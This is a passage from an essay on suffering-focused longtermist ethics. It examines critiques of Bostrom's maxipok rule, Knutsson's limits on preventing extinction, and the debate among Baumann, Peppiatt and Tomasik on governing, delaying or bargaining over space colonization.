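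They propose that altruists work on "grand challenges", meaning events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include existential risks, but also decisions about the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space.

Baumann would share many of these priorities, though he and the two philosophers worry about different losses. Suppose civilization fills every galaxy it can reach with bliss, except for one in a thousand, which it fills with torment. If a galaxy of torment is as bad as a galaxy of bliss is good, the future has 99.8% of its maximum value. The 0.2% loss would only just qualify as a grand challenge and would matter much less than the 5% lost under the world government. But for someone with suffering-focused values, the tormented galaxies might be the worst thing that has ever happened. Leaving half the galaxies empty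 instead would lose half the possible value but cause no suffering.

MacAskill and Assadi's mathematics also leaves out differences in how bad existential catastrophes are, which matter to Baumann. They divide an action's effect into the part that comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe and the part that comes from changing the value of the future if no catastrophe occurs. In the world-government example, the first part is a gain of 0.01 and the second a loss of 0.05. The division is complete only if all existential catastrophes are equally bad. If astronomical suffering counts as an existential catastrophe, switching from C to D appears to be a gain of 0.01, because the good future becomes one percentage point more likely. The calculation omits the loss of 0.90 from replacing extinction with astronomical suffering. Including it requires a third term for how bad the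 catastrophes are.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

One can accept all these counterexamples and still defend maxipok, because Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who commented on MacAskill and Assadi's work on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this argument in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*. He says that a heuristic can't be true or false, and that we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other heuristics the same people might use.

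MacAskill and Assadi argue against a more demanding version of maxipok, in which any action that is nearly the best overall must also be nearly the best at reducing existential risk. Cotton-Barratt isn't sure he would have accepted that version even when he generally agreed with maxipok. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding something better, not just proof that better actions exist. He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible. Most permanent changes away from the best futures might leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could have had, which would make them existential catastrophes.

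This is a fair defense against the world-government example, which may be unusual. Maxipok is also practical, because governments with very different ideas of a good future can agree not to end the world. *Beyond Maxipok*, a post on LessWrong, treats the rule as useful but incomplete, since avoiding existential risk is necessary for a good future but doesn't guarantee one. It recommends also preparing the world to reflect carefully on what to do next.

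The defense is weaker when the rare mistakes are very harmful. Suppose that following maxipok usually shifts one percentage point of probability from extinction to a good future, a gain of 0.01. Choosing D over C loses 0.89. It would take 89 ordinary successes to make up for that error, so a rule that was right 98 times out of 100 could still do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how often preventing extinction makes astronomical suffering more likely. Cotton-Barratt's weaker Dichotomy doesn't help here, because classifying more bad futures as existential catastrophes doesn't settle which of them to avoid first.

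### Limits on preventing extinction

Simon Knutsson, a philosopher affiliated with Stockholm University and Baumann's center, proposes a stricter condition. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), he concludes that measures against extinction should generally be limited to those that also reduce the risk of severe, large-scale suffering, or at least don't increase it. For example, he recommends moral improvement and helping victims of war in ways that prevent further conflict.

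He bases this on the ethics of imposing risks, not on a calculation of expected value. If we drive a badly injured person to the hospital a little too fast, we slightly endanger pedestrians, but we may save the patient from a lifetime of pain. Driving that fast to make someone's pleasure more intense would be much harder to justify. Knutsson thinks large-scale space colonization would be more like the second drive. The people who might suffer in a bad future can't consent to the risk, and they probably wouldn't be the same individuals who would enjoy a good one.

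Knutsson doubts that positive value exists, but says his analysis doesn't merely apply that view. He wouldn't call it a disaster if a lifeless planet stayed lifeless. He does think the deaths and suffering involved in human extinction matter, and treats them as billions of personal disasters.

Knutsson's condition would rule out D, which makes astronomical suffering ten times as likely. It might also rule out measures that most people would welcome. Suppose that under policy C, half of the 20% risk of extinction comes from an asteroid that we can deflect. If deflecting it doesn't change how a surviving civilization turns out, the probability of a good future rises from 79% to almost 89%, and that of astronomical suffering from 1% to 1.125%. With the values used earlier, expected value rises from 0.69 to about 0.78. On a strict reading of Knutsson's condition, we should deflect the asteroid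 only if we also found a way to cancel the added 0.125 percentage points of risk.

Knutsson's word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the billions of deaths from an impact would be a strong reason to make one. By expected value, deflecting the asteroid is worthwhile unless astronomical suffering is more than 79 times as bad as the good future is good. Someone who thinks it is that bad could still support the deflection if they also made the surviving civilization less likely to cause such suffering. Reducing that chance from one in 80 to one in 90 would keep the overall risk at 1%.

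## Whether, when and on what terms to settle space

Knutsson would generally accept measures against extinction only if they don't make severe, large-scale suffering more likely. In *The Importance of the Far Future*, Baumann's Center for Reducing Suffering sets a comparable condition for colonizing space, asking for significant social and political progress on Earth first, along with a suitable framework for governing space. The essay has no named author, but in his own essay on space governance, posted on January 7, 2020, Baumann also asks for rules before expansion.

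The progress the Center has in mind is mainly a wider concern for suffering, regardless of the victim's species or whether its mind is biological or digital. The Center also wants precautions, such as an agreement among AI companies on what to do if one of their systems seems sentient. Baumann (2020) described a similar good outcome in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session held that September. Society would have some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises that benefit everyone. His example was cultivated meat, which could reduce animal suffering while still giving meat eaters what they want.

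### Governing space before settling it

Baumann uses "space governance" to mean the laws, norms and institutions that structure what people do in space, and the means of enforcing them. Little of it exists so far. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 lets every country explore and use space but forbids countries from claiming sovereignty there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 would have added demanding rules about natural resources, but the biggest space powers never joined.

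Countries have since begun to write their own rules. *Space governance*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists laws in the United States and the United Arab Emirates that grant companies property rights in space, and a Luxembourg law meant to attract mining companies. More than 40 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, an American-led framework for cooperation in space, while China and Russia have announced a lunar program with its own rules.

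Baumann thinks that without agreed rules, there could be serious conflict, or a race in which everyone grabs resources before the others can and gives little thought to the risks. But distance is his most distinctive reason for wanting the rules to come first.

The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.3 light-years away, so sending a message to a colony there and getting an answer would take at least 8.6 years. If the colony started torturing digital minds, people on Earth would find out 4.3 years later at the earliest. A ship sent at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 17 years, so the torture would have gone on for more than 21 years by the time it arrived. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away, so nobody on Earth could police colonies there.

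Baumann therefore suggests building surveillance and enforcement into every colony from the start, so that they work without instructions from Earth. He does not say how to do this, and lists it among the questions that need research. Automated inspectors could, for example, control a colony's power supply. They would have to be powerful enough to overrule the colonists and reliable enough to apply the same rules for thousands of years. Such a system would itself be dangerous, because if its designers chose bad rules or a dictator took it over, nobody nearby could fix the problem.

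80,000 Hours suggests agreements requiring uncrewed missions to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch, so that some mistakes could be corrected. This would be much more useful for a probe on its way to a nearby star than for one 10,000 light-years away. It would also allow whoever controls the transmitter to direct the probe.

It is less clear what the rules should be. Baumann most wants to avoid an arrangement where each owner has a share of space and can do anything there. He concedes that this might work for commercial and selfish interests, and may well emerge by default. But it would make moral catastrophes impossible to stop, because nobody would have the right to intervene on someone else's territory.

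He offers three preliminary alternatives, assuming that they could be enforced. One is to keep property rights but let other actors veto a use of space if enough of them consider it malicious. Another is to give people no territory, only the right to use certain resources in certain ways, perhaps with the approval of a central authority, much as a builder needs planning permission. The third is to make space a commons under the shared, possibly democratic, control of many stakeholders.

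How well a veto works depends on its threshold. If it takes a third of all actors to block a project, and only a tenth care about digital minds, an owner could run simulations full of suffering without breaking any rule. If a tenth is enough, small groups could block harmless projects or demand payment for letting them go ahead. Licensing has the advantage of requiring permission before any harm is done, but it gives the central authority enormous power, and the malevolent actors Baumann also worries about would want to control it. A commons spreads power more widely, but farmed animals and digital minds would have no vote in it.

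Under any of these systems, powerless beings are safe only if enough of the people in charge care what happens to them. Good governance can give those who care a way to act, but it can't replace the moral progress that the Center asks for.

Ideally, Baumann writes, humanity would agree on a fair compromise between everyone's values and interests before colonizing space. He doubts that this is realistic in the foreseeable future, because it would take a massive improvement in how the world governs itself. He still sees some chance of influencing the rules, since governments mostly compete over short-term issues and few companies have a stake in the long-term ones. 80,000 Hours makes the related argument that a government that cares little about the distant future might agree to generous rules for it, because it gives up little by doing so and shows goodwill. But such a government may abandon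 the treaty once keeping it requires a real sacrifice.

### How likely is settlement?

In January 2020 Baumann thought it plausible that humans or their successors would eventually be able to colonize space, and at least possible that they would start settling other planets within the next few centuries. On May 20, in *Thoughts on space colonisation*, he asked whether they would want to colonize space.

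He compared space with two places that Europeans reached by ship. The voyage to the Americas was expensive but affordable, and the land was about as hospitable as Europe. Historians usually give God, gold and glory as the motives for colonizing it, and many emigrants hoped for a better chance to make their fortune. Even so, colonization took a long time, interest rose and fell, and some colonies failed. Antarctica costs about as much to reach, and aircraft have made the journey much cheaper. People could live there, but it isn't pleasant. Two centuries after its discovery in 1820, they have built little besides research stations.

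Baumann thinks space is like Antarctica but a worse place to live, because Antarctica has Earth's air and gravity. People also don't need the room, since there is unused land within 30 miles of central London in every direction. They are short of land close to valuable resources or existing infrastructure, and a space colony is by definition far from that infrastructure.

Baumann thought other motives would lead only to limited activity. People might explore out of curiosity, or mine valuable materials, without setting up large colonies. Future agents, particularly artificial ones, might want the vast amounts of matter and energy in space, though he noted that mining and energy production are a small part of today's economy.

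Baumann thought large-scale settlement would be more likely if people came to want as many beings as possible to exist, especially happy ones. This isn't a common value today, although some effective altruists hold it. Competition could have a similar effect if it rewarded whoever had the most offspring, including digital copies of themselves and worker robots, until Earth ran out of room. In *Thoughts on space colonisation*, he suggested that people who want to reduce s-risks might try to prevent such pressures from arising. This would go beyond setting terms for colonization by reducing the demand for it.

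His doubts seem to have grown after that. A later reply to a reader of the January essay is almost certainly his, because its author mentions having written more about space colonization in the meantime. In it, the author is more skeptical that large-scale settlement will happen anytime soon.

In the Future of Life Institute interview of March 9, 2023, Baumann called Mars a barren wasteland and wondered why anyone needed to go there. The host suggested that a settlement could save humanity after an asteroid impact or supervolcanic eruption on Earth. Baumann replied that people could build a bunker in Antarctica instead, since Earth would probably be less hostile than Mars even after a nuclear war. He added that the need for a refuge is a reason to have an outpost somewhere, not to colonize every planet. He was not very confident either way about whether space colonization would happen.

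In his writing, Baumann changed his view of how likely space settlement is, especially soon, but his conditions for acceptable settlement stayed much the same. The change may look larger than it was, because in January he was writing about how to govern settlement if it happened, and in May about whether it would happen.

His doubts are consistent with his concern, since even an unlikely expansion could account for most of the expected suffering. But they affect what people should work on now. In the question-and-answer session, Baumann said that one of the most likely reasons not to work on s-risks was that they might be too far in the future for anyone to do anything about them yet.

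### Would early rules last?

80,000 Hours warns that later decisions could undo the effects of early work on space governance, and that this is more likely the further away settlement is. Suppose, for illustration, that any set of rules has a 10% chance of collapsing in each decade. Its chance of surviving is then 81% for 20 years, 35% for a century, and 4% for three centuries. If Baumann is right to doubt that settlement will happen soon, his proposal is less likely to make a difference.

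One reader of the January essay compared space law with American treaties with native peoples, which often held only until settlers or the government badly wanted something the native people had. The reader thought the rules of war had lasted better, even though powerful countries sometimes break them. 80,000 Hours more hopefully cites the United States Constitution, which has survived while the population grew more than a hundredfold. But the American government had courts and an army within reach of every state, and still had to fight a civil war to keep the country together.

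Early rules could also last too long. In a century, people may have much better ideas about governing space, and 80,000 Hours notes that pushing for a framework now risks locking in a worse one. This objection applies more to passing laws than to studying them, and Baumann recommends research first. He wants people to compare possible systems, ask which ones governments might accept, and find out whether anyone could enforce rules across a galaxy.

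Advanced AI could make early rules irrelevant much more abruptly. Baumann raised this objection in January 2020, noting that AI might trigger large-scale colonization and that very powerful systems might not obey laws as humans do. He answered that existing laws might survive or set a precedent, especially if the transition was gradual and no single actor controlled it. Carson Ezell, discussing a research project on space governance, also thought specific regulations made before artificial general intelligence might not be very important. But Ezell expected some aspects of a framework to remain, and expected the values of the leading actors in space to become very important.

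AI might also make Antarctica a poor comparison. 80,000 Hours describes small, extremely fast probes that could build settlements from a blueprint and copy themselves, so someone would have to pay only for the first few. After 37 doublings, one probe would become more than 100 billion, or about one for every planet in the Milky Way. No biological humans would travel with them, so thin air or toxic soil wouldn't matter.

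Whoever launched the probes might determine the values of most settlements that will ever exist, and the decision could be difficult to reverse. To matter in this scenario, rules would have to be in force on the day of the launch, and the people or machines in charge would have to follow them, but the rules would not have to last for centuries.

In May 2020 Baumann thought the idea of a "godlike AI" that could cheaply terraform planets was too idealized and abstract, and he expected economic and technological limits to remain relevant. Forecasters now expect advanced AI much sooner than they did then. 80,000 Hours thinks it reasonable to expect transformative AI before any wide settlement of space, because such projects look very difficult without the automated engineering that AI would make possible. Even a superhuman engineer would face limits on energy and speed. Launch costs have also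 fallen, according to 80,000 Hours, from roughly $50,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and both the United States and China have proposed a Moon base. Finn Murphy, in *Forecast 2050*, interviews the founder of Starcloud, a company that wants to put data centers in space and has raised $170 million. The founder, who has an obvious interest in the idea, believes these data centers are the first step towards a civilization that uses energy on a far larger scale. Data centers in orbit are not space colonies, but demand for computing power is a reason to expand into space even if nobody wants to live on Mars.

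### Waiting or bargaining

Peppiatt sets a stricter condition than Baumann. *The Case Against The Stars* argues that we ought not to do something now if it is effectively irreversible, it carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe that we can't yet reliably prevent, and we could postpone it without giving up comparable benefits. Peppiatt thinks this rules out sending microbes to other star systems, launching self-replicating probes and founding independent colonies that could expand further, until someone demonstrates robust safeguards against suffering. Peppiatt treats settlement within the solar system differently, because it may be easier to govern.

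Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that we could wait, since a delay of a few centuries would use up a tiny fraction of the billions of years available. Supporters of colonization could reply that humanity might go extinct in the meantime. A refuge elsewhere in the solar system would reduce that danger, and Peppiatt's argument doesn't obviously rule one out. Competition between countries is a bigger problem for the argument. Humanity as a whole may lose little by waiting, but a country that waits can't stop another from launching probes, and might lose its chance to influence what they do. Waiting therefore requires an international agreement of the kind Baumann wants.

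A treaty can be in force and still fail, so it makes sense to ask whether safeguards work. The standard of proof matters, though, because nobody may ever be able to show that a colony will treat its digital minds well for the next million years. Requiring such proof could make the delay permanent, and by Bostrom's definition humanity might then have lost most of its potential. Colonies within the solar system could provide some evidence, because messages take only minutes or hours and outsiders could still intervene. But even these colonies would not be safe, since the energy of a single star might be enough for suffering on an astronomical scale.

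Tomasik doubts that people who want to reduce suffering could stop colonization. Someone would probably keep developing the technology unless extreme measures prevented it. Those developers would eventually hold most of the world's power, and they would tend to be the people who most wanted to expand. Tomasik therefore prefers a good chance of preventing some of the suffering to a tiny chance of preventing all of it. For example, a campaign with a 1% chance of stopping colonization would prevent 1% of the suffering in expectation, while a bargain with a 50% chance of reducing the suffering by a fifth would prevent 10%.

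The bargain would let others spread into space if they agreed, for instance, not to take wildlife with them or create simulations full of suffering. The two sides could start on a small scale now, by canceling donations that work against each other and giving the money to a project they both support.

Tomasik compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round, but both do better over time if they cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never cheated first. On this reasoning, people worried about suffering shouldn't be the first to work against colonization, but they could temporarily stop cooperating if the other side ignored their concerns.

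They may not have much to offer, however, because a promise not to oppose colonization isn't worth much if they can't stop it. The bargain is more plausible where the concessions are small. Someone who wants a galaxy full of flourishing people may lose almost nothing by leaving wild animals on Earth, but a company whose profits depend on suffering digital workers would have to give up far more. Even a willing partner could change its mind after launch, when it would already have what it wanted and would be light-years out of reach, so the safeguards would have to be on board when the ships left.
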